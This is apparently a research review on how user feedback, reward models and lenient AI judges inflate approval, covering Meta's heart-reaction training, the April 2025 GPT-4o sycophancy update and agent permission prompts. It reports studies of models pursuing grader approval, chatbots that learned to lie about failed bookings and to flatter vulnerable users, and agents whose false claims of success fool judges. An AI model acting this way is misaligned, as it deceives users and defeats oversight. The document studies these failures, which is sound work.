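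In the training experiment, the length penalty caused no significant change in sycophancy. However, in 14,375 answers to people whom forum readers had judged to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. This correlation suggests that a penalty on length could favour sycophantic answers, and that a penalty on sycophancy could favour longer or harsher ones.

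A developer can't find such side effects by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a correction can get identical results on such a test and still help or harm the trained model, depending on which language model the developer starts with. The test has to include answers that a model writes after optimisation against the corrected reward, and measure biases other than the one the developer set out to fix. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published corrections and found that none came with all this evidence. Twelve of them did report better results after optimisation, so the missing evidence doesn't mean the corrections failed, but their other effects are unknown.

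### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the theory so far, the language model needs no information about its raters. Answers that agree with the rater get higher scores, so training makes them more common. A capable model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model pursue the grader's approval. The versions came from different points in a single training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the developers' intentions when the two coincide, so the researchers put them in conflict. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents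 stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
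| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what the documents had taught it about the grader. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

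The strength of the trend varied between tests. The experiment didn't measure sycophancy, and its training run didn't aim to win human approval, but it bears on what correcting sycophancy might achieve. If a model has learned to pursue its grader's approval, penalizing agreement may teach it only that this grader dislikes agreement. It would then correct users' mistakes wherever it expected that grader, and might go back to flattering them where it expected a more lenient one. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern about safety training in general. Researchers could use their method to check for the problem in sycophancy by teaching two copies of a model opposite things about whether its grader rewards agreement, then comparing how the copies treat a mistaken user.

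## Assistants trained on reactions from their users

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its answers. Users of BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the public, gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2% between August and November 2022, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Only 31% of users ever clicked either button. Developers using the coding assistant Cider Chat rated about 0.6% of turns, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Many of BlenderBot's users had presumably come to try an experiment, which would make them more willing to rate answers than programmers with work to finish.

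BlenderBot's ratings were also much less generous than those on the online labour market. Just over half were thumbs-up, whereas 85% of ratings on the market ended up perfect. The reflected-cost model would predict a difference like this, since a thumbs-down doesn't cost a chatbot its income. But BlenderBot also made many obvious mistakes, and most of the thumbs-down were for nonsensical or off-topic answers.

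### Reactions in users' own words

Users also react in their messages, for example by thanking the chatbot or complaining that it misunderstood. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to look for such reactions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access to GPT models. About 12.8% of the 148,715 longer conversations contained a reaction, and dissatisfied messages outnumbered satisfied ones 27,711 to 8,186. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of 1,000 conversations from the same collection, nearly four times the share in *WildFeedback*. The count evidently depends on what researchers accept as feedback. Some count a rephrased question as a complaint, although the user may have thought of a better way to ask.

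By contrast, a large study of ChatGPT use, reviewed in Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, used an automated classifier to judge interactions from users' next messages. The classifier rated about three times as many interactions good as bad in late 2024, and more than four times as many in July 2025. However, people who labelled a sample by hand agreed only slightly more than chance, scoring 0.13 out of a possible 1.

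Even if the ratio did rise, the cause could be better answers, politer users or a change in what people use ChatGPT for. Chitchat, relationships and role play had more than seven good interactions for each bad one, compared with 2.7 for technical help. To find out whether users had become more lenient, a developer would need a second measure of quality, as Filippas and colleagues had for the labour market.

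Praise can also reward behavior that a model should avoid. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read these messages, they saw that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Some users were trying to get a model to break its rules and praised it to encourage it to continue.

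*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a related problem in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged conversations in which the assistant might distort the user's view of reality, make moral judgements for the user or take over personal decisions. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. So did conversations in which the user had come to believe something false, a harm users can't mark down until they notice it. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often because they regretted it.

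These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that users gave a thumbs-up because of the risky behaviour. But if users had noticed and disliked that behaviour, the flagged conversations should have received lower ratings.

### Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta trained its main assistant, Meta AI, on reactions from its users and tested the results on the public. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to add a heart, and they do so on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts predicted slightly better whether new users would come back. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds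 that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like an assistant may both give hearts and return.

The researchers then trained a reward model to predict whether a message will get a heart. If only one message in a thousand has a heart, a model can be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one, so they built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. The higher share of hearts multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of answer, which makes the predicted probabilities far too high. But because the multiplier is the same for every kind of answer, the ranking of the answers doesn't change, just as it doesn't under uniform leniency.

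The reward model scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. The researchers then had ten versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in the heart rate in live A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users. The correlation was 0.95, so the reward model could predict the popularity of ordinary updates. But none of the ten versions had trained on hearts directly, so the result doesn't show whether the scores would stay reliable once a model had trained to raise them.

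Han and colleagues next trained three versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. All three weighted a reward model for helpfulness at 0.7 and another for safety at 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, each version wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

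| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The gains were small in absolute terms. Users of the first version gave hearts to about 1,000 of every million messages, compared with 1,097 for the second version and 1,280 for the third. The researchers calculated that the true increase for the second version could be anywhere from 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although the same person may have sent many of them. The third version's 28% increase is much more certain, with a range of roughly 19% to 37%.

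The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. The difference between scores is more informative. A difference of 0.25 points, as between the first and third versions, means raters would choose the higher-scoring version's answer about 56% of the time. That is a noticeable loss of helpfulness in exchange for 280 extra hearts per million messages.

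The third version's answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but stayed about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the third sometimes ended conversations for no reason with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

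Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The farewell and the heart probably both resulted from a pleasant conversation ending. The reward model learned only the correlation, so training pushed the language model to say goodbye in conversations that weren't over.

Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and they considered it useful mainly for tone. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate, which a developer training on hearts alone would not have.

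### Votes for a cheerful tone

A heart is a sign of affection, so users may give it to warmer messages than they would reward with other forms of approval. Public votes on Chatbot Arena provide a check on this, because voters there choose the better of two answers. Arena, the organisation behind the site, had a language model classify the tone of the answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

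Voters preferred very negative answers to neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to people who had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative. When Arena adjusted its rankings for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

The votes do not show whether people prefer cheerfulness itself or other qualities that cheerful answers may have. For example, a model that writes warmly may also understand casual requests better. To isolate tone, researchers would have to rewrite the same answer in several tones and have people choose between them. Still, the same pattern appears with both hearts and votes, so the heart symbol is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

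### When silence is the only negative

The heart reaction has no negative counterpart. Meta trained its reward model using the 99.9% of messages without a heart as negative examples, although most users who received those messages had probably just read the answer and moved on.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, analyse this problem for signals such as copying an answer. In their model, a positive signal appears only if the user is satisfied and also takes the trouble to act, so

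chance of a signal = chance that the user is satisfied × chance that a satisfied user reacts.

In a hypothetical example, an explanation of a tax rule satisfies 90% of users, but only 0.1% of those satisfied users give it a heart. A warm farewell satisfies 60% of users, and 0.5% of those give it a heart. The explanation gets a heart 0.09% of the time and the farewell 0.3%, so a reward model trained on hearts would score the farewell more than three times as high, even though the farewell satisfies fewer people.

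If the chance of reacting depended only on the prompt, answers to the same prompt would still be ranked correctly, as they are when raters are more generous about some prompts than others. The ranking can be wrong when the answer itself affects whether people react, as a farewell seems to.

Silence also carries very little information when reactions are rare. If p is the chance that a user is satisfied and t the chance that a satisfied user reacts, then

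chance that a silent user is satisfied = p(1 − t)/(1 − pt).

For the tax explanation, silence lowers the probability that the user is satisfied from 90% to 89.99%. If half of all satisfied users reacted, silence would lower it to about 82%. As with missing ratings on eBay, silence is useful evidence only if satisfied people usually leave feedback.

Wang and colleagues propose training two estimators together, one for whether the user is satisfied and one for whether the user reacts. For each message that gets no reaction, the method estimates the probability that the user was satisfied, and the reward model learns from that probability instead of counting the silence as a rejection. They prove that the method removes the bias if the estimates are correct.

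Hearts alone don't reveal how likely satisfied users are to react. A 0.09% heart rate could come from 90% satisfaction and a 0.1% chance of reacting, or from 30% satisfaction and a 0.3% chance. The method therefore needs some other pattern in the data or an assumption about how people behave. Wang and colleagues tested it on datasets with explicit ratings, hiding some of the positive ones to imitate silence. The method performed well there, but real users may stay silent for reasons the researchers didn't simulate.

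A thumbs-down button gives developers some clearly negative ratings, but most users don't click, and their silence is still just as hard to interpret. Users who click may also differ from those who don't.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used reactions from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in training an update to GPT-4o, which became the best-known failure of this kind of training. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

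The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback, such as an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small change in reward weights can make a model favour flattery over honest correction. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction 0.5 points above a flattering answer, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the correction scores higher overall by 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. Training then makes the higher-scoring answer more likely. OpenAI hasn't given its actual weights, so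 this example shows only that its explanation is plausible.

The company's usual tests before release didn't reveal the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if those ratings favour flattery, the A/B test will too. Developers therefore need to check a model with a different signal from the one they trained it on.

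Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The measurements were favourable, and the company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI gave two public explanations within about a week, with different emphases. In the first, it blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and not considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, it attributed the shift toward sycophancy to a combination of changes, including the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It called this an "early assessment" and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said memory can make sycophancy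 worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Neither explanation reports training the same update again without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models. That comparison would show how much of the flattery the thumbs data caused, and whether the update would have gone wrong without it. Outsiders know only that the data went into a model that flattered its users, and that the company considers it a likely contributor.

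OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, it said it would change how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could help if people regret flattery later, but someone who never discovers a mistake may stay satisfied indefinitely. Several of the other promises would make the company rely less on users' immediate approval, whatever caused this failure.

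### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot trained on user feedback learns to harm vulnerable people. They used simulated users because training it on real ones would be unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more answers like those rated very good and fewer like those rated very bad, and repeated the process with the new model.

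They tested four situations in which harmful answers could earn approval:

- A user wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use.
- A user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it.
- A user was unsure whether to try something harmful.
- A user asked a political question that revealed strong opinions.

The chatbot learned to exploit the feedback in all four settings, often within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family developed similar problems. The training rewarded only approval, but it led to behaviour that went well beyond flattery.

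In a further test, only a small share of users approved of harmful encouragement, and their background information suggested that they were easily influenced. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when their descriptions differed from other users' in ways unrelated to gullibility.

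A model that had to treat everyone alike would do best by giving good advice, because 98% of users prefer it, but a model that can tell users apart can also please the other 2% by responding to them differently. The difference would barely show in average approval, because 2% of users can change the overall share of thumbs-up by at most two percentage points.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A deployed chatbot can draw a good deal of information about its user from the conversation and, in some products, from a stored memory of earlier ones. A developer who combines memory with training on user feedback provides both the information and the reward that targeting requires. OpenAI's update changed both memory and training on user feedback, but the company reported no evidence of this kind of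 targeting.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another language model filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some situations. In the booking task, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot then began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

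Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the training. With the added safety data, models sometimes scored better while still harming the targeted users. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests could therefore miss the problem if they don't include the kinds of user who trigger it.

The simulation can't show how often real users reward such behaviour, because the researchers designed the users' reactions. They also acknowledge that the setup with uncertain users was unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show whether the harm would grow. But for a developer with hundreds of millions of users, 2% is millions of people, so the feedback can matter even if it's rare.

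### Using reactions without chasing them

Users also know things that paid raters don't. A programmer can run the code, and a traveller knows which city they meant. Paid raters follow someone else's guidelines and judge answers to questions they may not care about. Users' reactions are also cheap to collect, and they cover whatever people ask.

Users' reactions can be accurate enough to learn from. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), independent workers who reviewed the bot's messages agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Some of the disagreements probably came from users' mistakes, while others may have come from faults that only the user could see. OpenAI likewise regards a thumbs-down as a sign that something has usually gone wrong.

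Reactions to single answers can also be used to train a reward model to compare answers. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, kept only one answer from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. The labels still came from people who had compared both answers, so the test doesn't capture the bias that arises when only some users choose to react.

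Written complaints carry more information than a thumbs-down because they often state what went wrong. Liu and colleagues had a stronger language model use these complaints to rewrite the answers that had prompted them, and a reward model preferred the rewritten answer to the original 89% of the time. But the stronger model could often fix the faults without reading the complaint. When it answered the question from scratch, its answer was about as good as the rewritten one, which won only 48% of the comparisons. Training on the rewritten answers helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

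Other recent research uses signals that users don't have to give deliberately. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) used such signals, especially mouse movements, to predict which of two answers people preferred, and found that they greatly improved reward models in a set of 695 comparisons. This approach could include people who never click thumbs up or thumbs down. It would still favour flattery if people prefer to read it, and users may object to a company recording their mouse movements.

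Developers can also use reactions to monitor a model instead of training it. Anthropic keeps thumbs data longer than ordinary conversations, so *Who's in Charge?* could track the risky conversations over about a year. Their share of rated conversations rose from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This doesn't prove that the assistant became worse. If newer models make fewer simple mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones.

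Thumbs-down ratings seem especially useful for human review, since they identify particular answers that may be wrong. A reviewer can check whether the assistant made a mistake or the user disliked a justified refusal. A reward model trained directly on the same ratings would penalise justified refusals as well as mistakes.

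## Lenient judges and what their approval tells an overseer

People can review only a small part of what AI systems produce, so developers leave much of the checking to AI judges. An overseer who relies on a judge needs to know what share of good work it accepts and what share of bad work it rejects (its true negative rate).

When bad work is rare, a judge can have high overall accuracy and a very low true negative rate. If 7.5% of items are bad, a judge that approves everything is right 92.5% of the time but catches none of the bad items.

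### Approval that tells an overseer little

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured both rates for 14 language models. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high school students, and all 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

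Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Suppose a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% reviews 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 925 valid items | 888 | 37 |
| 75 invalid items | 56 | 19 |

The judge approves about 94% of the items, and about 6.0% of those are still invalid. Before seeing the verdict, the overseer would have put the chance that an item is invalid at 7.5%, so an approval gives them very little information. A rejection raises the chance to about a third. The average verdict carries about 0.03 bits of information, compared with 0.38 from a perfect judge. The judge is right 90.7% of the time, slightly less often than one that approves everything.

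Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the 14. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. On the same 1,000 items, it would catch 40 faults instead of 19 but reject about 150 good items instead of 37. Its overall accuracy would be lower, at 81.5%, so a developer who chose judges by accuracy would pick the more lenient one.

A lenient judge also makes good and bad models look alike. If a share θ of a model's work is good, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% gives it a

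pass rate = 0.96θ + 0.75(1 − θ) = 0.75 + 0.21θ.

A model that produced only bad work would still pass 75% of the time, and a perfect one would pass 96% of the time. Raising the share of good work by ten percentage points raises the pass rate by only about two. This is scale compression again, although the judge gives only two marks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) analyses the general case, in which an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates very good ones. With these rates, the judge overrates any model whose work is good less than about 95% of the time.

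Jain and colleagues studied only one task, and all their judges date from 2025 or earlier. Their prompt also described the feedback as coming from a teaching assistant, which may have made the judges trust it more.

### Agents that claim to have finished

Newer judges have caught far more failures on a different task, but most are still too lenient. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded runs by computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a browser, phone or desktop computer to carry out tasks. Three people independently labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents had failed in 57% of the runs.

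The most accurate judge accepted 91.1% of the successful runs and caught 88.9% of the failed ones. The least accurate accepted 99.8% of the successes but caught only 46.3% of the failures. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges.

Sun and colleagues state that accepting unfinished tasks was every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes, but their table contradicts this. The strictest judge caught 92.2% of failures but accepted only 73.0% of successes, which works out to about 119 wrong rejections and 45 wrong acceptances. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances, about 84 to 74.

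The researchers also built a harder set of 284 runs, most of which had divided the human labellers. The best judge assessed 69.7% of them correctly. Rejecting every run would have done just as well, since 70% had failed. One lenient judge caught only 1.5% of the failures.

Sun and colleagues removed or changed parts of the record to find out what the judges relied on. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5–7%, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness. The judges evidently depend heavily on the agent's account, so a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success can easily fool them. The account is also useful evidence, since accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points without it.

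This makes the leniency partly selective. If a developer used such a judge to reward an agent, the agent would often earn a reward for falsely claiming success, but probably not for honestly reporting failure. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) warns that wrong acceptances could reinforce failures, whereas wrong rejections would mainly slow learning, but it didn't measure either effect.

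### Strict judges and cautious ones

Other experiments found judges that were too strict. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check 600 answers to very difficult exam questions. Varying the prompt and how much each model reasoned gave them 60 judges, with an average accuracy of 96.5%. On 124 answers, at least 90% of the judges agreed, but not all. Three of the models made mistakes on these answers only by rejecting correct ones, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so only by accepting wrong ones.

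These judges had an easier task than the ones that checked feedback on student programs, because each could compare the answer with the correct one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also treated the judges' verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of them agreed, so their experiment can't detect a mistake that nearly all judges make. Gemini 3.7 Flash may also have favoured the answers because they came from another Google model.

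A model can be more generous on one task than on another. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models graded their own and one another's answers on two benchmarks. Gemini gave the highest average scores on general conversation but the third highest on mental health support. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five judges scored answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic culture and language 2.0 to 6.6 points higher than native-speaking experts did, while GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points lower. In *UDHRBench* (2026), three judges missed human rights violations more often than they raised false alarms, and ChatGPT did the opposite.

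Judges with different standards can still agree on which model is best. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, had five judges assess 17 models as customer service agents. All five put GPT-5.4 first, but its pass rate ranged from 33.8% with the strictest judge to 58.6% with the most lenient. A company could use any of the five judges to pick the best model, but it would need to know which pass rate to believe before deciding whether that model is good enough for its customers.

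A judge can also be too generous to bad work and too harsh on good work. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score drawings of clocks, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). The models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. The researchers showed GPT-5 five examples for each score, but this didn't remove the problem. These errors can cancel out, so the average score may look right even when the judge scores the most important cases badly.

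### Whether judges learn leniency from people

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval, and people are often generous raters, so AI judges could have inherited their leniency. No published experiment seems to test this directly. Researchers could train some copies of a model on lenient human ratings and others on strict ones, then compare how often they reject work with known faults.

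Testing a model before and after it is trained on human approval would be simpler, but the results would be harder to interpret. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that models of the sizes it tested couldn't apply a grading rubric at all until they had learned to follow instructions. A change in leniency could therefore come from the model learning how to judge.

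The closest experiment concerns taste in writing. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah (2026) followed two families of small models through successive stages of training, including one based on preferences. The models' own stories became more predictable, but as judges they chose the more predictable of two stories about as often as before. They did become more easily swayed by length and presentation order. Training can evidently change a judge's habits, but this experiment can't show whether a judge accepts too much, because the judges only chose between two stories.

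A judge can also become lenient without any further training. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested a small Llama model as a judge of answers to questions about videos. The model's prompt contained four worked examples, each with a yes or no verdict. With two yeses and two noes, the model accepted about 55% of the answers, close to the 56.5% that human judges accepted. With three yeses and one no, it accepted 86% of the same answers. With three noes and one yes, it accepted 58%, so the opposite imbalance didn't make it stricter.

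The researchers think the model already leaned towards yes, so the extra yeses pushed it further while the extra noes only offset the lean. The result depends on a single set of mostly-yes examples, which also had a different mix of question types. But that set also raised the model's acceptance rate on a second collection of videos, to 83% compared with 63.5% for people.

### Correcting for leniency

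A majority vote among several judges can't correct a mistake that most of them make. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of their 14 judges, it rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items fooled all 14 judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that majority voting was unreliable because judges' errors weren't independent. Among the judges of computer-use agents, a vote by the best three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone.

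Rotating judges has a similar limit. Zhu and colleagues showed that rotating them across the test questions evens out the average differences between strict and lenient judges at no extra cost, but it doesn't remove any bias that all the judges share.

Jain and colleagues got better results by letting any four of the 14 judges veto a piece of feedback as invalid. This rule raised the true negative rate to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid fell from 4.8 percentage points under majority voting to 2.8. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

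They reduced the error further with a regression that estimates how lenient each judge is. For every pair of a writer and a judge,

pass rate = share of valid work × share of valid work accepted + share of invalid work × (1 − true negative rate).

Pairing each of the 14 writers with each of the 14 judges gave 196 pass rates. A program used these to estimate each writer's share of valid feedback and each judge's two rates, 42 unknowns in all. Without human labels, its estimates were off by up to 15.8 percentage points, because a high pass rate can come from good work or a lenient judge. With human labels for five writers, its largest error on the writer left out was 1.2 points.

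The regression assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every writer, which may not hold for a new model that makes subtler mistakes. It also corrects only the overall estimate, so an overseer would know more accurately how much of a model's work was invalid, but not which items to reject.

Requiring evidence can improve the individual verdicts. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a system from Microsoft called the Universal Verifier. It works roughly as follows:

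1. A language model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before seeing what the agent did.
2. The system finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion.
3. It scores each criterion, trusting the screenshots over the agent's claims when they conflict.
4. It checks for harmful extras, such as an unwanted item in a shopping basket, and then decides whether the user got what they asked for.

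On two sets of human-labeled runs, two older judges accepted between 22% and 60% of the failed runs. The Universal Verifier accepted 1% on one set and 8% on the other, but it also rejected about a third of the successful runs. Giving the older judges a newer language model made them accept fewer failed runs but reject many more successful ones. In one case, they went from accepting 45% of failed runs to 10%, and from rejecting 24% of successful runs to 44%.

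Some of the remaining disagreement may come from lenient people. After human labellers saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The verifier had probably pointed out faults they had missed, although some labellers may have deferred to it.

The table applies these rates to the same 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid. The Universal Verifier's rates come from the set on which it accepted 8% of failures. That set covers a different task, so the verifier's row is only an illustration.

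| Judge | Overall accuracy | Approved items that are invalid | Valid items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0 |
| Typical judge in Jain and colleagues | 90.7% | 6.0% | 37 |
| Veto by four of 14 judges | 90.7% | 5.5% | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.5% | 4.3% | 150 |
| Universal Verifier | 70.7% | 0.9% | 287 |

The judge whose approval is most trustworthy has the lowest accuracy. The veto helped a good deal in estimating overall quality, but it makes approval of a single item only slightly more trustworthy. Whether the Universal Verifier's strictness is worthwhile depends on what happens to rejected work. An agent can easily redo a web search, but a person may have to review each rejected report.

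Developers can also train a stricter judge. Sun and colleagues trained a small model on nearly 100,000 examples on which several strong judges had agreed, then trained it further on false claims of success. The share of failed runs it caught rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while the share of successful runs it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. Using it to judge the full test set costs about $1.36, compared with about $100 for the most accurate commercial judge. Changing the prompt is cheaper than training and can also help. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, more detailed instructions reduced the share of errors that were wrong acceptances from 81.3% to 52.4%.

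### People who approve almost every request

People also approve what AI systems do, sometimes dozens of times a day. Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic then made an automatic check the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

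The approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. The rate also leaves out actions that users have already told the program to stop asking about, and 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%, also from Anthropic. The increase could be feedback inflation, but the agent may also have improved, or users may have approved routine commands in advance. Separating these explanations would again require a second measure of quality.

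To test reviewers more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected only 143 of these requests, or 13.6%. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a reviewer catches dangerous requests at that rate while approving 97% of all requests, approval lowers the chance that a request is dangerous only from 0.10% to about 0.09%.

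The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth, which could explain part of the drop. In either case, an inattentive reviewer's approval is no more useful than a generous one's.

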